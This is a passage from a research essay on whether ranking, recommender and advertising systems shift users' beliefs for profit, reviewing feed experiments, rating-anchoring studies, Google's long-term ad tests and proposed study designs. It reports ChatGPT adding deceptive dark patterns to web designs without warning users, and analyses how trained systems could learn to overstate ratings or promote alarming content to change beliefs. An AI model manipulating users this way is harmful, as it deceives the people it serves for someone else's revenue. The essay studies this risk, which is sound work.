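If the explanation is right, it also helps explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, since users there would have kept the accounts that ranking had led them to follow. Studies in which people left Facebook entirely, and so stopped seeing those accounts too, are consistent with it. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which leaving the site reduced political polarisation. Another experiment, during the 2020 election, found that leaving reduced self-reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers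 had set in advance.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Tucker and Allen (2025) point out in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that experiments on platforms generally need the company's collaboration, which companies rarely give. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by using a browser extension that rearranged X's ranked feed on the participant's own computer. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight features.

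In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the study. The extension did not change their feeds for the first three days. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts down in some participants' feeds and added hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics to others. Each treatment had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
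|---|---|---|
| People in this experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards opponents in the final survey, out of 100 | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth in short surveys within the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |

The intervals for the final survey almost reach zero, so either effect could be tiny. But the two experiments gave results in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which would be unlikely by chance. Nearly three-quarters of participants said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience on X, so few can have guessed the experiments' purpose and answered accordingly.

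Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts had about as large an effect as increasing their number by a quarter. This might mean that adding a hostile post has a larger effect than removing one, but the confidence intervals are too wide to tell.

Participants also reported more anger and sadness in the short surveys when they saw more hostile posts, and less when they saw fewer. These effects on emotion were no longer significant in the final survey, which the researchers ran the day after the study ended. That survey shows that the effect on warmth towards opponents outlasted the sessions, but not how long it lasted.

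The 2024 version of the study found no significant effect on time spent, likes or shares. A later version, published in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reported the small drops in time and likes mentioned earlier. According to ScienceBlog, though, people shown fewer hostile posts engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. The effects on time and likes are probably small, since they were significant in only one version.

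### Five alternative rankings over six months

Stray and colleagues used the same kind of extension for much longer and on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. From September 2024 to February 2025, they compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives among 9,386 people. The first alternative moved compassionate or carefully reasoned posts up, and the second also moved insults and outrage down. The third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of the two parties. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

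Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, which is significant at the 5% level. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found, but that figure measures the change in warmth towards the other party alone. The 1.5-point narrowing came partly from people cooling towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party must have risen by less than 1.5 points.

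So small an effect warrants caution. The researchers had named ten main outcomes in advance. If the alternatives did nothing and the outcomes were independent, at least one of the ten would still pass the 5% significance threshold about 40% of the time. The 9,386 participants include anyone who completed one survey and kept the extension for a week. The researchers received only 5,700 responses to the survey before the election and 3,739 to the one before the inauguration. Short surveys within the feed showed no effects, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

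However, all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction, though only two of the effects were statistically significant. The size of the effect is also consistent with an earlier experiment by Levy, in which people who subscribed to news from the other political side became about one point less polarised. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the effect might be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankings.

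The experiment found no significant change in support for partisan violence, empathy with opponents, well-being or knowledge of the news. Knowledge of the news is the closest of these to a test of factual belief. Some people had news added to their feeds, so that up to 15% of the content came from credible outlets. This reduced their polarisation by 0.044 standard deviations but did not make them detectably better informed.

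### What Bluesky users believed about each other

The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can control the whole ranking. Brady and colleagues used it for *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, published in *Nature* in May 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users.

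The engagement feed showed people considerably more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one. It also changed what they believed about other people. According to Northwestern University (2026), users of the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, especially after the election. They also became worse at judging what others thought of toxic posts, underestimating how inappropriate others found them. The researchers had not expected people to err in this direction.

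Beliefs about what other people think are beliefs in the strict sense, because researchers can check them by asking those people. A feed could easily distort them. Someone who reads a hundred angry posts a day, without knowing how the feed chose them, may reasonably conclude that most people approve of those posts.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | What moved | What did not |
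|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | Time on the platforms, posts seen | Political attitudes, polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking on | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | Issue priorities, views of current events | Party identity, affective polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues, ranking off | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | No political attitude | The same attitudes |
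| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts up or down | 7 days | Warmth towards opponents | Emotions in the final survey |
| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings | 6 months | Affective polarisation | Empathy, news knowledge |
| Brady and colleagues | Three purpose-built feeds | 8 weeks | Beliefs about others' hostility and norms | Users' own posting, liking and sharing |

The length of an experiment explains little of the difference in results. Seven days were enough to change warmth towards opponents on X, while three months without ranking changed no measured attitude on Facebook. A short period can still limit what researchers find. In experiments by Liu and colleagues (2025), short-term exposure to skewed YouTube recommendations had limited effects on polarisation, but this is weak evidence about people who watch such recommendations for years. Stray and colleagues also class that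 work with studies on simulated platforms, where people may not behave as they do in their own feeds.

Whether an experiment turns ranking on or off probably matters more. Gauthier and colleagues found an effect only when they turned it on, and Guess and colleagues tested only turning it off. If that pattern holds on other platforms, experiments that remove ranking from long-standing users will keep underestimating its influence. So far, researchers have compared both directions only on X, during one period, and X's feed promoted conservative posts to users of both parties. A ranking that amplified each side equally might move individuals in opposite directions and leave average opinion unchanged.

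The outcomes also differ. Party identity is part of how many people see themselves, whereas few people have fixed opinions about a recent criminal investigation. Researchers at the University of St.Gallen suggest that such identities may take much longer than a several-week experiment to change. This would explain why the ranked feed on X changed some opinions but not partisanship.

Affective polarisation changed in two experiments with browser extensions, but not when Gauthier and colleagues switched people between X's own feeds. The most likely reason is that the extensions had a narrower target. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts and left the rest of the feed alone. Switching between a ranked and a chronological feed changes the mix of news, entertainment and politics at once, and people still see hostile posts from accounts they follow. The summary of the Prosocial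 Ranking Challenge similarly explains the null results at Meta by noting that those experiments tested different changes. Piccardi and colleagues also recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, in the months before an election.

### Whether changed opinions raised engagement

Together the experiments give good evidence that a system's choices can change what people think, which is the first link between influence and profit. None of them tests the second link, that the changed opinions increase engagement, because they randomise the feed, which can affect engagement and opinions separately.

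When Gauthier and colleagues switched X users from a chronological feed to a ranked one, engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations (0.03 to 0.25) and users' opinions became more conservative. But posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one, so the ranked feed could hold people's attention without persuading them of anything. The shift in opinion remained when the researchers allowed for how much people used X afterwards, so extra use can't account for all of it. This check doesn't show whether the new opinions led to extra use.

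Comparing participants who changed their minds with those who didn't would not answer the question either, because someone who was becoming more interested in politics anyway might change her views and also spend longer on the site.

The followed accounts illustrate the difficulty. When a user follows an activist she found through the ranked feed, X gains a supply of posts she is likely to read later. This is valuable to the company even if the activist never convinces her of anything, as in Freitas-Groff's example of a viewer who discovers a new video channel. If her opinions do change, that could be a by-product of an ordinary recommendation.

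A few results count against a strong second link, at least for hostility between parties. Ranking on X raised engagement without a detectable rise in affective polarisation, so the gain did not depend on people disliking their opponents more. Northwestern University reports that the engagement feed on Bluesky changed what people believed about others but did not significantly change how much they posted, liked or shared. Those measures do not include reading time or return visits, which might have increased.

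Stray and colleagues found that as polarisation fell, daily use dropped by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. If dislike of opponents kept people coming back, reducing it should have lowered use on all three platforms. However, the alternative rankings also changed what people read, and more interesting posts could have hidden such a loss on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, so the extra time on X does not prove that they enjoyed it.

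The experiments provide even less evidence on whether a company's ranking developed as it did because changing opinions benefited the company. Piccardi and colleagues and Stray and colleagues designed their own rankings to alter attitudes. Their results show that such a ranking is possible, but not what a platform's training or product tests have selected. Guess and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues compared a company's finished product with a chronological feed, which does not show why the company's ranking developed as it did. X's ranking would have had the same effect on opinions whether training had simply favoured popular posts, its owner had preferred one political side, or the company had kept that version because people whose opinions it changed came back more often.

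People spent more time on X when outsiders rearranged the feed for a different purpose, which led Stray and colleagues to warn against assuming that platforms have already found the best compromise between business and social good. If X's ranking was meant to maximise time, a browser extension could still increase it. This indirectly suggests that the ranking was less likely to have achieved the slower and harder gain that comes from changing users' minds. But X may have been maximising something else, such as replies or advertising revenue, and the extension could not measure what people did on their phones.

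## Evidence from shopping and advertising

An advertiser pays to change what people think of a product. If an advert convinces someone that a water filter removes lead, the filter company meant it to, and no AI system had to learn that the belief would sell filters. This section is about any further effect the shop's or platform's own software has when it displays ratings, recommends items and favours some adverts over others. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) draw a similar distinction in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*. An advert aims to persuade people to buy one product or brand, whereas a recommender uses data about many customers to make predictions about many products.

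Shops and advertising platforms also record what people buy and which adverts they click on, so their evidence bears more directly than the feed experiments on whether changing people's minds affects revenue.

### Displayed ratings that change people's own

Some services show each customer a prediction of how much she will like an item, for example four stars out of five. After trying the item, she gives her own rating, and the system trains on it. Designers usually assume that her rating reflects only her experience of the item.

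*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, a 2013 study by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, tested this assumption in three laboratory experiments. In two of them, participants saw a system's rating for a television programme, then watched the programme and rated it immediately. Their ratings moved towards the one they had seen. In the third experiment, analysis of individual participants showed that the effect grew in proportion to the change in the displayed rating. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just repeating the last number they had seen.

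A later overview by the same group, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), reports that raising or lowering the displayed rating by one star moves people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The group found this effect for films, television programmes, songs and jokes. Poor memory cannot fully explain it, because it occurs even when people have only just finished watching or listening. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) lists this effect among the known flaws in rating data, along with people's tendency to rate the same item differently on different occasions.

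The effect is hard to remove while the predicted rating stays on the page. In *Reducing Recommender System Biases*, Adomavicius et al. (2019) shifted a real recommender's predictions up or down and tested seven ways of displaying them. Ratings from people who saw the higher and lower versions differed by about 0.8 stars when the display gave a precise number and 0.45 stars when it was binary. No design eliminated the difference.

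But recommending items without showing ratings produced no detectable bias in people's later stated opinions of them. Most social feeds and many shops recommend items without displaying a personal prediction, so the effect may not occur there. The effect does extend to the average customer ratings that shops commonly show. In an experiment with jokes, average ratings and personal predictions had effects of about the same size, and showing both together had no more effect than showing one.

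### What people would pay

Participants might rate a programme more highly without liking it any more. The amount people will pay for something is a better test of how much they like it. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* describes experiments in which people bought digital songs at prices they named themselves. The researchers randomly altered the recommendations each buyer saw, and this changed how much people were willing to pay.

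Adomavicius and colleagues report in their overview that showing one more star raised willingness to pay by almost 20%, while Carlson School of Management's *Shawn Curley*, a profile of one of the researchers, gives 10–15%. Someone who would pay 50 cents for a song shown with three stars would therefore pay between 55 and 60 cents if it were shown with four. The effect remained when people had to listen to a sample first. People also cannot have been copying the rating as their price, because the ratings ran from one to five stars and the prices from 0 to 99 cents.

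People may have paid more because they took the rating as evidence that the song was good, which would be a change of belief. The overview lists this among several possible explanations, including that the rating reminds people of whatever they liked about the item. The experiments measured ratings and prices, and do not show which explanation is right.

### When a false rating would pay

Whether a system gains by displaying a false rating depends on what its designers train it to do. Suppose that a customer would give an item a rating of *t* if she saw no prediction, and that the system displays *p*. With a pull of 0.35, she gives the item

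*t* + 0.35(*p* − *t*)

The difference between the displayed rating and her own is then 0.65(*p* − *t*). Displaying the prediction removes about a third of the system's measured error because the customer's rating has moved towards the prediction. The system looks more accurate than it is, and its users have become more predictable, much as Russell feared.

Yet training a system to predict ratings does not reward it for displaying a false prediction. Its error is zero when *p* equals *t*, so an accurate prediction still scores best. The customer's movement towards a wrong prediction is a by-product. A company could still favour this effect without realising it. If staff compared a version of the site that displays predictions with one that hides them, they might keep the first because it would appear to predict better.

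If each extra star makes people willing to pay 10–20% more, a system trained on sales can increase them by overstating every rating, until customers stop trusting the ratings. Sales rise because customers think better of the product. This can happen within a single visit, so even a system trained only on short-term results could learn to overstate, provided it controls the ratings customers see.

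The feedback loop also seems less dangerous than it first appears, because it prolongs a mistake but does not make it grow. Suppose a system overstates an item by one star to everyone and then trains only on the new ratings. Those ratings are 0.35 stars too high, so the next prediction is too high by the same amount, and the one after that by about 0.12. For the mistake to grow, something else, such as a reward for sales, would have to keep pushing the ratings up.

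In all these experiments the researchers set the ratings themselves. The results are good evidence that a displayed rating changes what people say and how much they pay, but the researchers did not train a system to see whether it would exploit this effect. Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has examined whether the effect lasts even a day, so it is unknown how useful it would be to a system that optimises for long-term results.

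### Beliefs about films people have not seen

Aridor and colleagues measured beliefs more directly, on a real service called MovieLens. This free, non-commercial website predicts how users will rate films but does not show the films. For six months in 2021, the researchers followed 1,006 users and asked them about films they had not yet seen.

For each user, the researchers ranked the 750 unseen films that the system predicted the user would like most. They divided each successive set of three films at random between three groups, so that the groups were equally promising. The system could recommend films only from the first group. Films in the second group appeared in surveys but not in recommendations, and films in the third appeared in neither.

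The surveys showed users a film's title and poster, but not the system's prediction, and asked what rating they expected to give the film and how sure they were. Asking about a film draws attention to it, so the second group shows how much of a recommendation's effect comes from attention alone.

| Group of films | Chance that the user watched the film | Chance that the user opened its details page |
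|---|---|---|
| Neither surveyed nor recommended | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Surveyed only | 1.4% | About 1.2% |
| Eligible for recommendation | 3.0% | 5.7% |

Recommending a film more than doubled the chance that someone watched it, while drawing attention to it made little difference. Recommendations also changed beliefs. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved the rating they expected towards the system's prediction. These changes were larger when users had also read the film's details. Users who were already confident had less room to change.

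The researchers probably missed some of the effect, because they could measure a changed belief only in users who had not yet watched the film. The comparison therefore left out anyone whom the recommendation immediately convinced to watch it.

Users were also more likely to watch films that they expected to like and felt sure about. Together these results suggest that recommendations change beliefs, which then affect choices. Influencing shoppers' beliefs could increase sales in the same way. The evidence that beliefs affect choices is weaker than the evidence that recommendations change beliefs, because the experiment randomised recommendations and not beliefs. Recommended films also appeared on the home page, where users could open their details in one click, so convenience may account for some of the extra viewing.

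MovieLens had no reason to mislead its users and tried to make accurate predictions, so a user who came to share those predictions may have become better informed. A commercial shop could use the same trust to sell whatever earned it the most. Aridor and colleagues note that the long-term effects matter more when a firm optimises its recommendations for profit.

The beliefs were also narrow. Watching a film made users more certain about similar films, but the researchers found no such effect from a recommendation alone. If shopping works the same way, recommending a water filter might change what a customer expects of that filter without changing her opinion of other filters or her tap water.

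### How Google separated habit from immediate response

Google has measured lasting changes in how readily people click on the adverts beside its search results, and has connected these changes to its advertising revenue. Three Google employees explain how the company studied them in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015). They call a fall in readiness to click "ads blindness" and a rise "ads sightedness".

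An ordinary test cannot isolate such a change. Suppose half of users keep the present arrangement of adverts and half get a new one. If the second group clicks more after three months, the reason may be that the new arrangement shows them more adverts, that three months of seeing it has changed how they respond to adverts, or both.

Let C(*h*, *s*) be the number of clicks from people who are used to arrangement *h* and now see arrangement *s*. The ordinary test compares people used to B who see B with people used to A who see A, and this difference has two parts:

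C(B, B) − C(A, A) = [C(A, B) − C(A, A)] + [C(B, B) − C(A, B)]

The first bracket is the immediate effect of seeing B. The second is the effect of what people have learned, because its two groups see the same adverts and differ only in what they saw before.

In an invented example, users accustomed to A click 20 times per 1,000 searches when they see A and 23 times when they first see B. After three months of B, they click 21 times. The ordinary test shows a gain of one click, which combines an immediate gain of three with a later loss of two as users became less willing to click.

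Subtracting one effect from the other is unreliable because the immediate effect drifts with the season and with every other change to the site. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for this with a statistical model, because the learned effect is often much smaller than the drift. They used two experimental designs instead.

The first adds a final period in which both groups see the same adverts, so any remaining difference must come from their earlier experience. This gives reliable measurements, but only after a treatment that may last for months.

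The second gives results while the test is running. Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. One group of cookies saw B every day. Each day Google also drew a fresh group from a large pool that otherwise saw A, and showed it B for that day only. Both groups saw B on the same day under the same conditions, but only the first had grown used to it. The difference between the groups estimates the second bracket of the equation.

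### What users learned and what Google changed

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, users' readiness to click moved quickly at first, then more slowly, and settled at a new level. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute this mainly to the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant the adverts were and how good the pages behind them were. People clicked more after good adverts and less after bad ones.

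This could reverse the result of a short test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an extra advert on each page immediately raises clicks by 8%. Users then gradually become 12% less likely to click, with about 40% of that fall in the first month. After two weeks, the page with the extra advert still gets about 5% more clicks than the original. The gain disappears just before the end of the second month, and the page eventually gets about 5% fewer clicks. A company that ran two-week tests would keep adding adverts and end up with less revenue from each search.

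In 2011 Google added the long-term effect of showing each advert to the function that decides which adverts can appear beside search results, and in what order. This gave more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. Google also halved the number of adverts on its mobile search pages over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the reduction was good for both users and the business, though their summary gives no revenue figures.

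In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) write that revenue and engagement often conflict as objectives for LinkedIn's feed. They designed experiments to track how adverts change members' behaviour over time.

The main doubt about Google's measurements is that people delete cookies, so a three-month study covers only those who kept theirs. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that there is no reason such a fault would follow advert quality so closely. They also checked that larger changes produced larger effects. But each observation took about three months, so their models rest on very few data points. The models were also much worse at predicting the effects of changes to the page's design.

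### A changed user as a source of revenue

Google's study comes closer than any of the feed experiments to showing all four links at once. The company's choices changed its users, and those changes raised or lowered its revenue. Google measured this effect, traced it to the adverts responsible and altered its ranking as a result. The case also refutes a strong version of Freitas-Groff's objection, that any gain from changing users would be too small to distinguish from noise.

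This evidence falls short of the full claim in two respects. First, Hohnhold and colleagues write of an average "attitude towards ads", but they measured how readily users clicked and did not ask anyone what they thought. Users may have come to believe that Google's adverts were worth their time, or they may have learned to skip part of the page without forming an opinion about it. Second, no system discovered the effect unprompted, because staff suspected it, designed experiments to find it and wrote it into the objective.

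The company said the change was also good for users. In this case, influencing people was a way to earn revenue, and the most profitable way to do it was to show them better adverts. An incentive to change users is therefore not always an incentive to harm them.

This good outcome depends on users being able to judge what they get. Someone who clicks on an advert for cheap flights and finds none knows at once that the advert wasted her time, and she trusts the next one less. But someone who buys a water filter she doesn't need still gets clean water and has no reason to click less, so a system that learns from later clicks gets no signal that anything went wrong.

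Including long-term results in the objective could even make the second case worse. Suppose a platform ranks adverts by the payment for each click multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. Two water filter companies both pay 50p a click. One advert reports the results of local water tests, and 2% of people click on it. The other warns of poison in the pipes, and 3% click. For every 1,000 showings, the first advert earns the platform £10 and the second earns £15.

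| Effect counted, per 1,000 showings | Test results | Poison warning |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks today | £10 | £15 |
| Later clicks, if the warning makes 20 people click on two more filter adverts each | £0 | £20 |
| Total | £10 | £35 |

Both companies chose their own message to persuade people. The platform chooses between the messages, and its ranking shows the alarming one to more people, although nobody at the platform has an opinion about water. If the ranking counts only today's clicks, the worry is a by-product for the platform, even if the advertiser intended it, but if it also counts later clicks, the worry itself becomes a source of revenue.

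Google's method would probably not have found this gain. Its models predicted users' responses from general measures of quality, and a few dozen three-month studies could not have shown that one subject, such as water safety, makes people click more. That protection came from the coarse measurements, so a platform that estimated the later value of each advert separately would lose it.

Predictions of this kind also affect who sees an advert. If the filter company asks to reach every adult in a city, and the system estimates each person's chance of clicking, the warning will go mostly to people who already worry about their water. A survey would then find more worry among people who saw the advert than among those who did not, even if the advert had convinced nobody. Researchers measuring an advert's influence therefore have to choose at random who sees it.

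Another limitation of the user experiments, which Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge, is that randomising users shows how users react but not how advertisers do. Experiments on feeds can similarly miss how publishers respond.

### Selling inside a conversation

Search pages show adverts beside the results, but a chatbot can put a commercial suggestion into the conversation itself. Shi and colleagues, whose study of manipulative replies found that people often miss flattery, cite reports that conversational search services have tried "sponsored follow-up questions". These are paid suggestions for what the user might ask next.

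A sponsored question could influence a user in either of the two ways that Aridor and colleagues distinguished. It might only draw attention to a product, which had a small effect among MovieLens users. Or the user might take it as the assistant's own advice and so also learn something about the product's quality. Recommendations that provided such information had a much larger effect. A clear label should bring the question's effect closer to that of drawing attention alone. The comparison is only suggestive, because films on a free website are very different from products in a conversation.

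Participants in Shi and colleagues' study readily noticed invasions of privacy, overconfident claims, and replies that seemed biased or commercially motivated. They were more likely to miss subtler tactics if they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Most resisted manipulation when they recognised it.

The researchers asked people to compare the replies in written scenarios. Real users would probably notice less, because someone choosing a water filter has no neutral reply to compare with the one on her screen. The study also did not measure what anyone bought or came to believe about a product.

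Shi and colleagues cite experiments by Luguri and Strahilevitz on "dark patterns", web page designs that mislead or pressure people into a choice. Subtle versions more than doubled the proportion of people who signed up for a dubious service, while aggressive versions provoked a backlash. If the same holds in conversation, a company that tested AI sales assistants and kept the most profitable would probably select tactics that customers do not notice.

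Manipulative selling can also appear without any such test. Krauß and colleagues found that ChatGPT added deceptive elements to web designs without being asked, including layouts that play on the fear of missing out, and did not warn its users. It plausibly learned this from existing websites, since an audit of about 11,000 shopping sites by Mathur and colleagues found thousands of dark patterns. A small shop that asked a chatbot to build its sales page might therefore mislead its customers even though nobody had trained the chatbot to increase the shop's sales.

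This makes it harder to work out why an assistant favours a product. Its answers might reflect payment from an advertiser, training on purchases like those El and Zou simulated, or sales talk absorbed from the web. A company could remove the direct reward for persuading users to buy by separating the adverts from the model that writes the answers and keeping advertising revenue out of that model's training. But if its staff chose between versions of the assistant by advertising revenue, they could still select one that steered conversations towards profitable subjects.

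## Studies that would show a deployed system changing beliefs because it pays

Google's study of its search adverts came close to testing all four links between influence and profit, but it did not measure beliefs, and no system discovered the effect through training. A study of the tap-water shop could fill both gaps. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shop has 50 million customers in the European Union and that one in five thinks their tap water is unsafe. Its recommender learns from sales and can show customers filters, kettles and the alarming article, among other items.

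### Whether the recommender changes beliefs

Researchers would randomly assign customers to the shop's ordinary recommender or a comparison version for a year. The comparison version could show random recommendations, as Carroll and colleagues did in their 2022 simulation, but these only approximate having no recommender. Their ideal comparison was a user who could see and take in everything on offer, but nobody can collect data on such a person. Random pages would also influence people, because some of the pages would contain the article, so the experiment would measure the difference between two influences.

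A polling company, rather than the shop, would ask customers about their water before and after the year. The pollster can follow everyone in the original groups, including those who left the shop, so researchers will not mistake a change in who uses the shop for a change in beliefs. The pollster should ask something with a checkable answer, such as whether the water at the customer's address exceeds the legal limit for lead, so that researchers can tell whether customers became better or worse informed.

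The comparison assumes that people answer honestly, that similar people drop out of each group, and that one customer's recommendations do not affect another customer's beliefs. The last assumption is the weakest, because outside sellers may rewrite their listings to suit the ranking, and both groups would see the new wording. Clementson argues that, because of such effects, the risks can be serious even if findings about short-term persuasion are mixed. If sellers write separate listings for each country, researchers could randomise whole countries instead, but the EU has only 27 countries to randomise.

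### How many people the study needs

For a 5% two-sided test with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, the number of people in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. When 20% of customers distrust their water, one standard deviation is 40 percentage points.

| True effect, in standard deviations | Change in the share who distrust their water | People needed in each group |
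|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4 points | 1,600 |
| 0.05 | 2 points | 6,300 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 points | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 points | 157,000 |

Effects are likely to be small because most customers will never see the article. If the recommender shows it to one customer in twenty and the article newly convinces 30% of those who see it, distrust rises by 1.5 percentage points across the whole group.

If researchers question the same people before and after, and the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the required numbers fall by about half, to 3,200 for an effect of 0.05 and 20,000 for 0.02. But if 22% of participants drop out, as in the experiment on X's feed, researchers must recruit 28% more.

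A smaller study can easily miss an effect that matters to the shop. With 1,000 people in each group and no earlier survey, researchers have a 20% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Even if they find no difference, the 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.09, so distrust could have risen by as much as 3.5 percentage points. In the earlier example, each convinced customer bought an average of 0.27 more filters over the nine visits after the first, so a rise of that size across 50 million customers would mean about 470,000 extra filters sold.

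To claim that the recommender has no important effect, researchers should decide beforehand the largest effect they would consider unimportant. The whole confidence interval then has to fall within that limit. If the limit is 0.02 and the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of showing this requires about 52,500 people in each group, which is more than are needed to detect an effect of 0.02.

An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. If the recommender shifts the beliefs of 2% of customers by half a standard deviation and has no effect on the rest, the average effect is 0.01 standard deviations. A study of all customers would need 157,000 people in each group to detect that. If researchers correctly guess who is susceptible, such as parents of newborns, they need only about 63 in each group.

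Researchers must also guess which beliefs to ask about, because a shop with millions of products could profit from many different beliefs. If they test 20 beliefs, they need a stricter significance threshold to allow for the extra chances of a false positive. To detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, they would then need about 12,000 people in each group instead of 6,300.

### Whether changed beliefs raise spending

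The shop's records, joined to the survey, would probably show that people who distrust their water buy more filters, but that alone would not show that making someone distrustful sells filters. A common approach, mediation analysis, estimates how much the article changes belief and how much more believers spend than other people who saw the same page, then multiplies the two. The second estimate could still be confounded, because people are randomly assigned a page but not a belief.

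Suppose that one customer in ten has a new baby. Of these parents, 60% distrust their water, compared with 15% of other customers. Whatever they think of their water, the parents buy an average of 0.5 filters a year, for preparing bottles, and other customers buy 0.1. Customers who distrust their water then average 0.22 filters, and the rest average 0.12. A mediation analysis would attribute 0.10 extra filters to each change of mind, although in this example changing someone's mind has no effect on how many filters they buy.

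Adjusting for new babies would correct the error, but researchers can adjust only for causes they have measured. The purchase may also come before the belief and produce it, because someone who has just paid for a filter has a reason to decide that she needed it.

A better design randomly assigns half the customers to see the alarming article for one month, while the others see an equally prominent guide to fitting a filter. Both groups then see the same shop for the rest of the year, as in the final period of Google's experiments. The pollster surveys a sample from each group at the end of the first month, before customers make most of the purchases being counted.

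If the article raises distrust by 5 percentage points and later sales by 0.0135 filters per customer, that works out to 0.27 extra filters for each changed mind (0.0135 ÷ 0.05). This calculation assumes that the article affects later purchases only through that belief. The article might also remind people that filters exist or make them anxious about their homes in general. The fitting guide controls for the reminder. To test for other effects, researchers could use several articles that differ in how much they alarm people. If later sales rise in step with distrust, and articles that convince nobody don't raise later sales, other explanations become less likely.

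Detecting a change in sales takes a larger sample than detecting a change in beliefs, because most customers buy no filter in a given year. It would take about 1,000 people in each group to detect the 5-point rise in distrust, and about 17,000 in each to detect the matching rise in sales, if customers buy an average of 0.2 filters and buy independently of one another.

Frightening people about safe water for research would be hard to justify, so researchers could do the reverse. They would find customers who wrongly distrust their water, then post the official test results to a random half and the fitting guide to the rest. If the people who learned that their water was safe then bought fewer filters than the other half, their worry had been increasing the shop's sales.

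### Changing what the training counts

The next experiment trains three versions of the recommender, one to maximise sales at the present visit, one over three months and one over a year. Each version has the same catalogue, prices, past records and amount of training, and serves its own random group of customers. Staff must not replace any version during the experiment, because that would add a second round of selection on top of the training.

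If distrust rises with the length of the horizon, it is more likely that the system creates distrust as a means to later sales, because those sales count only in training with a longer horizon. If distrust is equally high in all three groups, the system probably shows the article because it increases sales on the day it appears, as the version with the coupon did.

However, the yearly system might favour articles of every kind because they bring readers back, and some of those articles might happen to be alarming. A further group can test this with a recommender that also trains on a year of sales but gets no reward for later purchases of filters or bottled water. If distrust in this group is as low as in the one-visit group, the yearly system recommended the article because of those later purchases, but if distrust is still high, something other than those purchases explains it.

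This design can miss persuasion that pays immediately, such as when a language model changes a customer's belief and sells her a filter in the same conversation. Lengthening the horizon might then make no difference, even though changing her belief was still a means to the sale.

A flat result is also hard to interpret if the training was too weak to find the gain. The shop could check for this by adding a version of Krueger and colleagues' unit tests to its live catalogue. Suppose earlier experiments have shown that an accurate guide to limescale loses a little revenue today but sells more descaler over the year. If the yearly system never learns to show this guide, weak training may also explain why it doesn't show the water article.

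Researchers also need several separately trained copies of each version, because one copy may adopt the article by luck. If each copy serves 4,000 customers and differences between copies account for 0.1% of the variation in beliefs, the required sample grows about fivefold. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations then takes about 31,000 customers for each horizon, spread over eight copies. An analysis that accounts for the small number of copies would need slightly more.

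### Simulating customers whose beliefs stay put

Researchers would still need to find out whether the shop would have shown the article anyway. To do this, they have to simulate customers whose minds recommendations cannot change, and then make the comparison in Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering.

Researchers could start with a learned user model like the one Carroll and colleagues built. From a customer's history, it would estimate what she believes about her water, then predict what she will buy and how the next page will change her belief. Researchers would then make a second copy of the model in which, as in a path-specific objective, each customer's belief develops as it would under a default recommender, whatever the system shows her.

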